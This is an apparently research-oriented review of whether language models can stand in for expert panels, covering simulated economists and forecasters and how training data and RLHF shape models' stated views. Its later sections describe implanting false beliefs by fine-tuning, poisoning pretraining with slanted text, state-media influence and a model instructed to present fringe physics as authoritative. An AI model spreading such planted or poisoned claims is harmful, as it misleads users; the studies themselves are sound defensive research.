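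Measurement error would produce much the same pattern, however. Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences, so an advantage of 0.02 in similarity makes one answer about seven times as likely as another. An accident of wording could easily turn "agree" into "strongly agree". A method that could not distinguish the five answers would give each about 20%, and the averages range from 13.9% to 24.2%. The inferred positions also matched the economists' most common answer much less often than the votes did, at best 38.3% of the time. They still correlated with the economists' average answers (at best 0.57), so the method picks up some signal, but its results are weak evidence of hidden strong positions.

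### Which economists the models resemble

The models also matched some economists more often than others. Gürdal and Torul compared matches with different economists on the same proposition, so the subject of the question can't explain the differences. Thirteen of the 15 models were significantly more likely to match Nobel laureates than other panellists, and the estimates ranged from 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points.

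Gürdal and Torul also compare two groups with economists at other institutions: "freshwater" economists, whom they describe as market-oriented and identify by affiliation with Chicago or the Hoover Institution, and "saltwater" economists, from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. Thirteen of the 15 models were more likely to match freshwater economists than those at other institutions, and the models generally favored saltwater economists too. The advantage was 3.8 points for freshwater economists and 1.9 for saltwater ones with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.8 and 1.9 with GPT-5.2. It was larger for freshwater economists in 10 models.

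Differences this small could come from how economists vote rather than what they think. The models almost never answered "strongly agree" and never abstained, so an economist who often did either would rarely match them. If economists who report high confidence tend to choose "strongly agree", this may also explain why all 15 models were less likely to match them. Gürdal and Torul attribute the lower match rate to confident economists more often holding minority views.

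Another of their tests gave the opposite result. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 impersonate three economists, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. On the 346 propositions where the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane disagreed most, 14 of the 15 models were closer to the simulated Acemoglu. But these positions were Claude's guesses, converted into votes using embeddings. The evidence for a political lean in either direction is therefore weak.

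### Confidence as a predictor of agreement

The models' average confidence was 7.47 out of 10, compared with 5.78 for the economists. If we read these scores as percentages, every model's confidence was higher than its match rate.

| Respondent | Average confidence | Match rate | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 57.8% | 52.4% | 0.218 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 0.061 | 0.238 |
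| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 58.9% | 0.101 | 0.247 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.4% | 61.2% | 0.192 | 0.277 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.8% | 64.6% | 0.206 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.7% | 51.6% | 0.212 | 0.296 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.1% | 45.2% | 0.391 | 0.396 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and match rate when answers are grouped by confidence. Thirteen of the 15 models had a lower calibration error than the economists. But the economists had rated their confidence in their own answers, not the chance that their colleagues would agree. An economist who confidently disagrees with most of the panel therefore counts as overconfident, even if that economist turns out to be right. The same applies to the models, so the calibration error measures only how well confidence predicts agreement with the majority.

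Even for that purpose, the raw scores were not much use. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch), so lower is better. A model that always stated its overall match rate, *p*, as its confidence would score *p*(1 − *p*). For GPT-5.2 that is 0.636 × 0.364, or about 0.231, slightly better than its actual score of 0.238. The other 14 models would also have scored better by always stating their own match rates.

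Some models' confidence scores would still be informative after correcting for general overconfidence. On the most divisive third of propositions, higher confidence predicted more matches for Grok 4, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not for Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gürdal and Torul also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell the most as disagreement among economists rose, while Grok 4.1's hardly changed.

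### Surveys about people's own work

Security analysts probably write much less about their daily work than economists, who often publish their views on policy. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested models as substitutes for staff in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks. It used six models, most of them old or small, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 and two Llama models.

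Researchers first surveyed six professionals about the use of AI in their centres. They then gave each model descriptions of the six and had it answer for all of them, ten times. A model's answers agreed only partly between runs, but they agreed with each other more than with the professionals' answers. In most cases, the similarity between a model's answers and the professionals' was zero. Unlike those in the economics study, the models also didn't agree much with one another.

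Six people who disagreed widely with each other can't represent a profession. Some of the questions were also poor tests of expertise. For example, a model given only a person's role, industry and similar details has to guess how far their centre has automated its work, because that is a fact about one workplace.

Giarimpampa and colleagues also compared totals instead of individuals, by having the models reproduce the results of an earlier study of 20 practitioners. The models did well on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the overall shapes of two distributions. Most did badly on chi-square divergence, which is the sum of (*P* − *Q*)²/*Q* over all answers, where *P* is the model's share and *Q* the real one. Dividing by *Q* gives more weight to errors on rare answers, which the models overestimated. An eight-point error adds ten times as much to the sum for an answer that 5% of people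 chose as for one that 50% chose. But 5% of 20 people is one person, so the chi-square result depends heavily on chance.

For a longer comparison, Giarimpampa and colleagues used the SANS Institute's annual surveys of security operations centres from 2017 to 2025, except 2020. The models' estimates of each year's percentages were poor throughout and did not follow the changes in the real answers. They were no better for years before the models' training cutoffs than for later years, so any memorization of the published reports doesn't seem to have helped. The researchers recommend using models to try out questionnaires and suggest hypotheses, but not to replace experts.

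### Judging evidence that the prompt supplies

Models did better when they were given the evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a test on 24 papers about whether a virus resembling the mouse mammary tumour virus causes breast cancer in humans, an open question with conflicting evidence. Three specialists from a group of seven assessed each paper's reliability, the strength of its evidence, and whether it met each of ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same at their highest reasoning settings.

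The researchers added each model's answers to those of the three experts and checked whether agreement within the group fell. Overall, agreement did not fall with GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano, but it fell with both Gemini models, which were too lenient. For example, one paper only correlated changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, but the Gemini models gave it 8 and 10 out of 10 on the criteria for causation. On questions that required long written answers, all four models' answers were as similar to individual experts' answers as the experts' answers were to each other.

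This standard is easier to meet than it sounds. Three experts form three pairs, and adding a model creates three more, so half of the pairs in the new average are the same as before. The experts' written answers overlapped only moderately, often because each expert made different points, and the models' longer answers had more chances to overlap with them. GPT-5, one of the models under test, also scored the overlap. The researchers consider the risk of bias negligible because GPT-5 wasn't told which model's answer it was scoring and wasn't asked to pick the better answer. They also checked a sample of its scores, but human scoring of all the answers would be more convincing.

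Similar ratings also don't mean that the models noticed the same flaws. A human reader had found 13 contradictions within the papers. When the models read the full papers, only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any, and they found only one. When they read just the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11.

It may be easier for a model to judge a supplied paper than to report a field's opinion. The paper limits the range of reasonable answers, whereas to report an opinion the model has to estimate from its training data how common each view is. But the studies differ in too many ways to establish this. The cancer study used extended reasoning, detailed instructions and a looser measure of success. Its experts also appeared less divided. On multiple-choice questions, at least two of the three experts agreed 92% of the time, although with three options random answers would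 produce that result 78% of the time. A better test would be to give one model the same questions with and without the papers, and compare both sets of answers with the same experts' answers.

### Simulated forecasters

Studies of economic forecasting come closer to such a test, because researchers varied the information in the prompt. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks about 40 experts each quarter to predict US inflation, unemployment and other figures. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini impersonate its members for every quarter from 1999 to 2023. The prompt described a forecaster's education, job and employer, and gave the economic data available at the time and the human panel's past median forecasts.

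The model's median forecasts were close to the humans' and generally more accurate one to four quarters ahead. For example, its average error in predicting the three-month Treasury bill rate a year ahead was 1.15 percentage points, compared with 1.21 for the human panel. Results for the current quarter were mixed.

Hansen and colleagues then removed information from the prompt in stages. Removing the personal details made the forecasts only slightly worse, and the difference was usually not statistically significant. Removing the economic data as well reduced accuracy more clearly. When they also removed the past human forecasts, the error for real GDP was 53% larger four quarters ahead and more than seven times as large for the current quarter. They take this as evidence that past human forecasts contain valuable information that the data lacks. But this last prompt contained no figures,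 and the model had to state real GDP in dollars, so it had to recall even the current size of the economy. Removing the human forecasts while keeping the data would show more clearly how much the model relies on experts.

Personas made no measurable difference to accuracy in a similar study of the European Central Bank's survey. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) selected 2,368 descriptions of people with expertise in European monetary policy and had GPT-4o answer the survey as each of them in 50 quarterly rounds, from 2013 to 2025. They also had it make 100 forecasts per round without a persona. The simulated panel's accuracy was similar to the human panel's.

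The personas also disagreed very little. For inflation in the following year, the standard deviation of forecasts was typically 0.24 percentage points among the humans and 0.04 among the personas. The middle half of the human forecasts typically spanned 0.3 points. For the personas that range was zero, so at least half of the 2,368 simulated experts typically gave exactly the same figure. This is a greater loss of variety than among simulated philosophers, and it makes such a panel nearly useless to anyone who treats disagreement among forecasters as a sign of uncertainty. In the US study, by contrast, the spread of the model's forecasts matched the humans' almost exactly in some quarters and differed markedly in others.

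Models might also get past events right because the outcomes were in their training data. Hansen and colleagues told the model to ignore anything after the survey date, and tested its recall by asking it for the actual figures. The real GDP figures it gave were 38 times as far off as its forecasts for the current quarter. They conclude that the forecasts did not come from recall. This is good evidence against exact recall, but training data about the financial crisis of late 2008 can influence a model's forecasts even if the model can't reproduce any figures. That kind of influence could explain one of their results. While US interest rates were near zero, human forecasters predicted a rise within a year, but the model's forecasts stayed near zero until rates rose in 2015. The model may instead have just projected the current rate forward.

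Forecasts for the period after a model's training data ends avoid the problem. In 2024, the human panel's median forecasts were often more accurate than GPT-4o mini's. The best simulated forecaster generally beat the best human, but with only four quarters of data, that could easily be luck. Iadisernia and Camassa report that GPT-4o remained competitive with the human panel in six rounds from 2024 and 2025, though its performance differed notably from the earlier period. A model with current data can probably forecast about as accurately as the experts' median forecast, but these few rounds don't show that it does better. The US version also used the experts' own earlier forecasts, which would no longer be available if a model replaced the survey.

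## Experiments on training data

The models in these comparisons often agreed with one another more than with the experts they were meant to match. They were probably trained on much of the same public text. If that text gives some views more weight than experts do, it could bias many models toward those views.

### Text shares and expert shares

A survey counts each expert once, but a body of text represents experts in proportion to how much they write and how often other people copy or summarise their work.

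Suppose that 100 economists study a disputed policy, and that 30 think it works and 70 think it doesn't. Each writes nine articles about it, except for five of its supporters, who have newspaper columns and write 249 each. The supporters then supply 1,470 of the 2,100 articles. In general, the text share of a view is

*s*₁*w*₁ / (*s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂),

where *s* is the share of experts on each side and *w* is the average amount they write. Here it is 0.3 × 49 / (0.3 × 49 + 0.7 × 9), or 70%.

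A model that stated views in proportion to how often they appear in this text would back the policy 70% of the time, or every time at a temperature of 0. It might still estimate correctly how expert opinion is divided, because a single article reporting a survey of economists is better evidence of the profession's views than a thousand columns. Uneven text should therefore distort a model's own stated view more than its estimate of what experts think.

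Prolific authors are only one source of imbalance. A famous argument reappears in textbooks, encyclopedias and student essays, while replies to it may stay in journals behind paywalls. English dominates training data, so experts who publish in other languages count for less. The data also preserves old debates, because it includes books by philosophers who have died, whom a survey leaves out. The models agree slightly more with Nobel laureates than with other economists, which may reflect how much people write about laureates.

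Experts who never write about a question aren't represented in the training data, and some of what experts know is rarely written down. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked a group of models to write up an imaginary discovery by LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory. The prompt described a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models flagged that a neutron star can't be that heavy, and none flagged that LIGO could not detect such a large black hole.

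Political text shows how much a body of writing can differ from a poll of people's opinions. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026) that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, closely matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so the wording had spread widely. Waight and colleagues point out that governments give their text away while many publishers of high-quality text restrict access. Academic fields may have a milder version of this problem, since journals often charge for access and blogs usually don't.

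### Training a model to assert a claim

To find out whether text changes a model's views, researchers have to change the text it is trained on. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.3 70B, an already post-trained model, on 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers mixed these documents, about 20 million tokens per claim, with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV Golf tour in 2022, to absurd ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

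A claim typically began to appear as fact in the model's answers after 2,000 to 10,000 training documents. The researchers also tested whether the model used the claims in indirectly related work. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models usually relied on the false claims in such tasks, except for some of the absurd claims.

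Most of the claims also survived direct challenge, although the model often gave up the absurd ones. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. In a test with another model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that facts from 10,000 training documents withstood push-back better than facts supplied in the prompt.

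The implanted claims still differed from ordinary knowledge in some ways. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones based on a smaller model's internal activity. It identified most implanted claims as false, but not the most plausible ones.

Training was also more likely to work when the original model found the false answer plausible. The probability that the model gave to that answer before training explained about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. Informed people find both sides of an open question plausible, and a model probably gives each side some probability, so training should change its view on such a question comparatively easily.

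Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the results were about the same. It mattered much more whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly. If pretraining works the same way, the number of documents expressing a view influences a model far more than whether experts support it.

It is far from certain that this result applies to real open questions, because the documents in the experiment never contradicted each other. Training data on an open question contains arguments, replies to them, and further replies. The documents also made factual claims, so the experiment doesn't show that the same method would change a model's view on a moral question, such as whether eating animals is wrong.

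### Slanted text from the beginning

Text that arrives at the end of training may have unusual influence. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) instead mixed slanted text into pretraining. They trained small models from scratch on web text plus short passages that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They gave each model pairs of new sentences that were identical except for swapped company names, and recorded which sentence it assigned the higher probability. Models trained without the slanted text favoured the promoted company a little over half of the time. The table gives the increase over that rate, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest models, which had 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

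| Slanted share of pretraining text | Smallest, before post-training | Smallest, after | Largest, before post-training | Largest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

For the largest model, 0.001% of the text was about 520,000 tokens out of 52 billion. This small amount of slanted text probably had such a large effect because web pages seldom compare these companies directly, so it made up much of the text on that question. This suggests that a view's share of the text about a question matters more than its share of all text. The effect was not proportional to the amount of slanted text, since a hundred times as much did not double the effect on the largest model.

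Post-training on ordinary chat and safety examples removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. The 2.6 points left in the largest model may be noise, since each pair of companies had only 20 test comparisons. But in an earlier experiment, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), models trained on slanted text still favoured the promoted side after post-training, in factual as well as product comparisons. Graf and colleagues' largest model is far smaller than commercial models, so their result can't show how much of a pretrained view remains in one after post-training.

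### Text and political stances

Waight and colleagues came closer to testing a disputed question. They further trained versions of Llama 2 13B on Chinese-language documents from one of three sources: news the government scripted, other state-controlled news from the same dates on the same topics, or random web text that excluded both. Every version then had the same kind of English-language post-training. The researchers gave each version 144 Chinese-language prompts about China and compared its answers with those of the model trained without the extra documents.

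After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answer was more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. After 64,000 articles, it answered that China was a democratic country, not an autocracy. The version trained on the same amount of random web text answered that China was an autocratic state.

Even the random web text made answers more favourable on average, so Chinese-language text in general explains part of the effect. But the scripted news had more influence than other state-controlled news about similar events, which suggests that its wording or slant mattered as well as its subject. The 80% figure measures how often answers moved, not how far. Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, so the new documents had less earlier text to outweigh than they would in most current models.

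Retraining a large model on different text is expensive, but some developers publish their training data, so outsiders can compare it with the finished model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined samples of the training data for Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The pretraining data had 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and Olmo's post-training data had 4.5 to 6.3.

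The researchers also measured stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. They calculated the data's stance on each issue as (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* and *O* are the numbers of documents that support and oppose a policy. They measured the models' stances from answers to 239 statements, running each statement in 72 versions, 30 times per version. The stances of models and their data had an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation was already 0.92 between Olmo's base model and its main pretraining data, so the political lean didn't originate entirely in post-training.

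Ceron and colleagues stress that a correlation doesn't establish a cause. The different pretraining datasets also had nearly the same pattern of stances (an average correlation of 0.96), so a model's views would probably correlate almost as well with a dataset it had never trained on. The correlation doesn't show that models reproduce the shares in their data, either. If each of a model's stances were exactly twice as strong as the corresponding stance in the text, the correlation would still be 1.

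### Differences between countries and languages

Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers studying their models mostly have to compare answers. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in six languages (reported in Dolan 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). Each model then rated how positively its own description portrayed the person.

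Western models were generally more positive about figures associated with human rights and inclusivity. Chinese models were more positive about figures associated with state stability, and more critical of Chinese dissidents. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says the effects may be relatively small in isolation. Because the models rated their own descriptions, some of the differences could come from how they rate text rather than how they describe people.

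These comparisons can't show whether the data or the post-training is responsible. An American company and a Chinese one may choose different text, but they also hire different people to write and rate examples, give their models different standing instructions, and operate under different laws. Any of these could produce the same pattern. The study also found differences within countries, with Google's Gemini favouring progressive values and xAI's Grok leaning towards conservative nationalism. If the two companies pretrain on similar web text, post-training is the more likely cause, but outsiders can't check this.

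Asking one model the same question in two languages removes some of these complications, because the company and the model stay the same. Waight and colleagues had nine people compare GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English prompts, without telling them which was which. The raters judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of pairs. On prompts that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese-prompted answer about half the time. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to the government, relative to their answers in English, in countries with less press freedom.

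The language comparisons still don't isolate the effect of pretraining data, because companies can post-train a model more heavily in some languages than in others. Chinese text might also be more favorable to China's government even without state control. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that none of their studies could prove the claim alone. Together with the training experiment, the comparisons make it likely that state-controlled text affects commercial models, but they don't show how much.

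Whatever the cause, the language of the prompt is a problem for anyone using a model as a proxy for experts, because the model's default answer may depend on whether the question is in English or Chinese, while the distribution of expert opinion stays the same.

### Fringe papers and mainstream answers

Collins and colleagues use the word "malignment" for adjusting a model so that it promotes controversial claims. They set up two custom versions of ChatGPT without retraining GPT-5.1. One was for gravitational waves and the other was for the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetic interactions. For each, physicists chose ten papers from viXra, an online archive of work outside the scientific mainstream. The team uploaded the papers and instructed the model to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references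 that led back to viXra.

Two experts then marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10, and the customised version scored between 0 and 2. For example, it answered that LIGO had detected real signals but that they were not ripples in spacetime. The team members who weren't physicists could not tell the good answers from the bad ones without help.

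The study shows that a model will present fringe physics fluently when someone supplies the papers and tells it to trust them. It doesn't show that ten papers in a training dataset would have any effect. It also doesn't separate the influence of the papers from that of the instructions, which would require a test that supplied the papers without telling the model to trust them.

Collins and colleagues also argue that ordinary models usually give mainstream answers in science because mainstream text dominates the internet, and that those answers could change if the balance of online discussion shifted. The training experiments make this plausible, but the study didn't test it.

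When mainstream opinion is divided, a model has no dominant answer to repeat. One of the study's questions, whether a deeper law of physics can explain the fine-structure constant, was open. The expert's answer was "we don't know yet". According to a summary, GPT-5.1's answer was that nobody has explained the constant, but that it probably follows from a deeper theory, such as string theory. The two experts scored the full answer 6 and 10, their largest disagreement about the ordinary model.

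Slanted answers would also be harder to detect on such questions. The experts could recognise the viXra answers because physicists agree that gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime. If someone configured a model to favour one side of a real dispute, its answers could look like those of a respectable physicist on that side. An expert might disagree but would have no accepted result to show that the model was wrong.

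### Writing to change what models say

Using models as proxies for experts gives people a reason to interfere with the training text. If a government began asking a model whether a disputed policy worked, the policy's supporters might gain more by publishing another thousand articles than by persuading another economist. Suppose the 100 economists in the earlier example write nine articles each, so the 30 supporters supply 270 of the 900. Another 360 articles in favour would raise their side's share of the text from 30% to 50% without changing any economist's mind. Models can produce such text cheaply. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of generating 40,000 documents at about $80 with one model and $16 with another.

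When Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, the models completed 3% to 10% of them, which suggests that they had trained on the material. Waight and colleagues believe that any influence on models has so far been unintentional, because the material was written to sway people. But they expect governments and companies to start writing with models in mind, and some bloggers already discuss doing so.

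There is less evidence about deliberate campaigns. Graf and colleagues showed that slanted text can influence a small model, and they estimate that enough planted text could pass through one openly published filtering process to have an effect. They simulated the planting instead of trying it on real websites, and commercial developers may filter differently. Neither study documents a campaign that successfully changed a commercial model's view on an open question.

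If such campaigns work, the easiest targets will probably be questions that few people write about. A thousand new articles would add little to what already exists on the minimum wage, but could outnumber everything written about a dispute among a few dozen specialists. Waight and colleagues similarly expect institutions to have the most influence when they produce a lot of text with consistent wording, in a language that is otherwise scarce in training data. Comparing a newer model with one trained before a campaign began offers a partial check, since the campaign can't have affected the older model. If their answers differ, however, the cause could also be new evidence or a change in post-training.

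## Experiments on post-training

In experiments by Graf and colleagues, post-training removed most of the slant that small models had picked up from their pretraining text. Post-training can also introduce a slant, because it rewards some answers over others. With RLHF, a slight preference among the people who rate answers can become a view that the model states almost every time.

### How a small majority becomes a single answer

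RLHF has two steps. First, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that gives every response a score, *r*. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If 55% of raters prefer the response that supports view A and 45% prefer the one that supports view B, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

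In the second step, training adjusts the language model to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of the model's responses *y* to prompts *x*. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model, where KL measures how far the trained model's probabilities, π, are from the base model's, π₀. A larger β means a smaller penalty, and so a weaker pull towards the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the solution:

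π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(β *r*(*x*, *y*)).

When there are only two possible responses, this multiplies the base model's odds of giving A by (55/45)^β. The table shows how often the trained model would give A if the base model gave it half the time or a fifth of the time.

| β | Base model gives A 50% of the time | Base model gives A 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 23% |
| 10 | 88% | 65% |
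| 30 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

At β = 1, a model that initially favoured neither answer reproduces the raters' split exactly. The reward model therefore retains the information that 45% of raters disagreed, and stronger optimisation discards it. The second column shows that the balance of views in the pretraining text still matters at moderate values of β but hardly at all at high ones.

Even if a model perfectly reproduced the split among raters, it would not match the distribution of expert opinion unless the raters were experts. Raters also judge whole responses, so one view could win because the responses supporting it were better written.

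*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes preserving disagreement among raters by fitting several reward functions instead of one. For every pair of responses, the share of functions that score the first higher should match the share of raters who prefer it. In the example, 11 out of 20 functions would score A higher. Developers could train a separate model on each function and pick a model at random for each reply, which would give A about 55% of the time even if each model never varied its own answer. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of functions can come close to matching the raters, although finding an exact match is computationally intractable in general.

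Reinforcement learning may also narrow a model's answers for a reason unrelated to how raters split. It trains the model on its own replies and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Tomihari (2026) argues in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* that models represent different texts so similarly that rewarding a word in one context also raises its probability in others. This would make a model more confident in whatever it already tended to write.

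### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested the effects of strong, one-sided training. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism, and tolerance of uncertainty versus a wish for structure. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

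The researchers trained 12 copies of each model, one towards each side of each dimension. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on the preferred answers. They also trained Llama with RLHF and GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, the method Shi and Haupt used. The training data included no questions about work or family.

They then gave each copy new questions with three kinds of prompt. The first was neutral and showed which side the model took by default. In the second, they told the model to answer from one side or the other, and it passed only if it followed both instructions. In the third, they asked which answer expressed a given side, and the model had to be right about both sides. These are the results for Llama, including a later attempt at repair.

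| Stage | Takes the trained side by default | Follows either side on request | Recognises both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided fine-tuning | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The effects spread to topics the model had not trained on. Llama took the trained side on 99% of the questions about work and family, and followed both instructions on 1%. The effects also spread from multiple choice to free writing. On a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side, Llama's written answers to neutral prompts moved from 4.00 to 6.09.

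A model can default to one side without losing flexibility. GPT-4.1 mini took the trained side almost every time at every DPO setting, but it could still follow both instructions on more than 80% of questions at the weakest setting, compared with below 25% at the strongest.

With RLHF, Llama's default moved further as β rose, from taking the trained side 52% of the time at β = 5 to 69% at β = 20 and 92% at β = 1,000. These results are less certain than those for fine-tuning, because many of the trained models put less than half of their probability on the two answer letters. In free writing, the models followed instructions less well the longer they were trained, and those trained at low β ended up less flexible than those trained at high β. This is the opposite of what we would expect if optimisation pressure alone caused the loss of flexibility.

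Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on some of the questions. At β = 1,000, a 75/25 split moved the default to 93%, about the same as unanimity (92%), while a 55/45 split moved it to only 70%.

The effect for the 55/45 split was much smaller than the formula seems to predict. The reward models in this experiment had learned a typical score gap of at most 0.01, not 0.20. Each had trained on around 240 comparisons in about seven steps, so they had probably not reached the best fit. Even unanimous preferences, for which the best-fitting gap is infinite, produced gaps of only 0.08 to 0.50. The outcome depends on β multiplied by the gap, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. With a gap of 0.01, β would have to be about 600 to match the 99.8% in the worked example.

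### Has the model forgotten the other side?

A model might fail to answer from the other side because it can no longer identify which answer belongs to that side, or because it can but does not comply. Dierking and colleagues found that when a model failed to follow an instruction, it had usually also failed the recognition test on that question. They conclude that refusal accounts for only a small part of the loss.

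Another possible explanation is that the model had learned to pick the trained side's answer whatever the prompt asked. Such a model would be right when asked to identify the trained side's answer and wrong when asked to identify the other, so it would also fail the recognition test. Llama's free writing suggests that this habit was part of the problem. When told to argue for the side it had not been trained towards, Llama averaged 6.28 out of 7 for compliance before training and 5.12 after, so it could often still write from a perspective whose answer it almost never picked from a list.

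A second experiment also weakens the case for a link between recognition and flexibility. The researchers took 719 political survey questions, held back about half for testing, and used the rest to train Llama towards the majority views of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Its success at following both instructions fell from 46% to 31%, but its recognition score rose from 13% to 33%, so lost recognition can't explain the decline in this experiment.

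Dierking and colleagues trained the one-sided Llama models only on questions about which answer expressed which side. This restored the models' ability to answer from either side and left their default position unchanged on most dimensions. The researchers point out that these recognition prompts were worded much like the instructions to answer from a particular side, so some of the improvement may be transfer between nearly identical tasks. The small amount of training needed suggests that the first round had made the other perspective harder to elicit but had not erased it.

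Dierking and colleagues say their setup is not meant to characterise deployed models, whose post-training usually combines many objectives and values. They also trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance. If ordinary post-training has a milder version of this effect, it would matter for simulated panels, which rely on a model's ability to answer from perspectives other than its default. It could be one reason the simulated philosophers disagreed too little.

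To prevent the collapse, the researchers propose adding a second penalty to the RLHF objective. The developer chooses a target share for each view, and the penalty grows as the model's answers move away from those shares. In theory, the model should still give the minority view however large β becomes. With a target of 55/45, a reward gap of 0.20 and a weight of 1 on the target, view A's share would level off at about 60%.

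In principle, a developer could use the expert distribution as the training target. Dierking and colleagues tried a version of this, with promising preliminary results, but their version measures shares across many questions at once. A model could meet a 55/45 target by always taking one side on 55% of the questions and always taking the other on the rest. It would have the right overall balance but misrepresent expert opinion on every question.

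### Several views in one answer

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time may still present a range of views if that answer includes several. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the variety that post-training appears to remove can still be found within single answers. They asked the base version of Llama 2 7B and its post-trained chat version 434 short questions on controversial topics, five times each, and had GPT-4 classify the answers as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

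The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its five answers often disagreed. The chat model's answers were about 11 times as long and mostly gave both sides, and did so consistently. On another set of 50 open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues looked for content in the base models' answers that the chat model had left out, and found that most of it was unhelpful. They describe the change as one from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one answer covers the range of views people consider reasonable.

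This is compatible with the results of Dierking and colleagues. RLHF trains a model to give whichever kind of response scores highest, so the model will learn to cover both sides or argue for one, depending on which raters prefer. Llama 2's developers presumably rewarded generally helpful answers, while Dierking and colleagues deliberately rewarded a single perspective.

However, an answer that covers both sides doesn't show what share of experts holds each view. Philosophers largely agree about the external world and split almost evenly over abstract objects, but "philosophers disagree" is true in both cases. The base model sometimes answers yes and sometimes no, which at least gives proportions, although they may not match those among experts. Some of the questions also had clear answers. For example, "no" is a better answer than "both" to the question of whether there were dinosaurs on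 Noah's Ark.

More recent work trains models to cover many views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used a dataset of social situations, each with a list of perspectives that a model generated and people reviewed. They rewarded three small models mainly for the share of the listed perspectives that a response covered and for how distinct its perspectives were from one another.

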